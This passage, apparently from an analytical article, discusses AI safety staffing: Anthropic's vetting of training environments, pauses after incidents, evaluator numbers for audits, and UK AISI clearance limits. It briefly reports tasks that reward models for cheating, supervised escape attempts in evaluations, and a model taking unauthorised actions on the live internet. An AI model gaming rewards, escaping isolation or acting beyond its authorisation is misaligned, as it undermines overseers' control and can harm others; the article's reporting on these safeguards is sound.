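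Checking had also become a bottleneck in training. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks, which it calls environments, and a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not remove or repair flawed tasks as fast as they accumulated.

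In April Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and asked the people who had written the tasks to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say why, though overworked reviewers may do this more often. It is improving the detection and tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

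After the July incidents, Anthropic gained time in a similar way by pausing external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. It told Axios that the training pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review. A pause lets a fixed number of reviewers catch up, but it delays training, so a company with close competitors will be reluctant to pause often.

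Product engineers couldn't fill every gap. In July, Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). That summary is machine-written, so the number may be wrong. Recruiting specialists still makes sense, because knowing a company's software doesn't help someone judge whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a bomb-maker.

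### Who will do the promised audits?

New laws and company promises are about to increase the demand for outside checks on AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people this work will require.

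The answer depends mostly on the kind of check. The table assumes ten developers, teams of six, and 220 working days a year. It allows 20 working days for each visit, in line with the evaluators' voluntary standard.

| Arrangement | Full-time evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| One visit to each developer a year | 5 or 6 |
| A visit before each of four releases a year | 22 |
| One resident team at each developer | 60 |
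| Resident teams from five organisations at each developer | 300 |

A proper annual audit would probably take much longer than 20 days, so the first row is a minimum. The second row doesn't show peaks in demand. If six developers released models in the same month, they would need 36 evaluators at once, and some of those people would have less to do for the rest of the year. Residents avoid that problem and learn how the company works, but they take up far more of a scarce workforce.

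A register of auditors would help developers find one and might keep out unqualified auditors, depending on its entry requirements, but it wouldn't produce more auditors. If a law sets a deadline before enough people can do the technical work, developers will probably turn to large consultancies, which have thousands of staff who can check whether a company followed its written procedures but far fewer who can check whether the procedures work.

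Anthropic has also made each evaluation more demanding. It asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test system is isolated, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to monitor each run as it happens. If this added five days to each visit, the figure in the second row of the table would rise from 22 people to 27. The work also requires infrastructure engineers, whom a group of biologists or machine-learning researchers may not have. AISI's own incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, suggests that even a large and well-funded evaluator can struggle with this work.

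Much of the demand currently falls on the same few organisations. METR has a team inside Anthropic, has reviewed OpenAI's July incident and is due to review Anthropic's incidents. AISI could take on some of the testing, since Burnham has offered its services to the companies, but it would need more staff to do that while also writing international standards and advising other governments.

### Where pay, clearances and experience mattered

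Pay limits did less harm at AISI than the cybersecurity surveys would suggest. The most likely reason is that AISI needed only about a hundred researchers and could offer them influence and access to senior politicians, which few other employers could. A hospital can't offer the same to someone who installs patches every week, so salary and workload matter more for that kind of post.

Security clearance and nationality rules limit whom an employer can hire, even if it pays well. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but that non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Two common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moved to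 the UK when the institute opened couldn't normally get the highest clearance until late 2033.

AISI can recruit people from abroad to attack a chatbot's safeguards, but it needs people who have lived in Britain for years to compare the results with the most secret intelligence about who might use them. GovInsider reports Wallich's concern that experts without a long history in the country can't share what they know in classified settings. Training can't shorten a residence requirement, but a government could start vetting likely recruits earlier or keep more of the work unclassified.

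The cases differ most in how quickly an employer can find people. Anthropic redirected 150 engineers as part of an effort that most teams completed within months, whereas AISI was still appealing for research directors despite its money and strong reputation. The engineers already had a profession and knew the systems they were to protect, while a research director needs the much rarer skill of choosing what a team should study. A planner who treated both cases as a shortage of "AI security talent" would probably fund a single programme that suited neither group.
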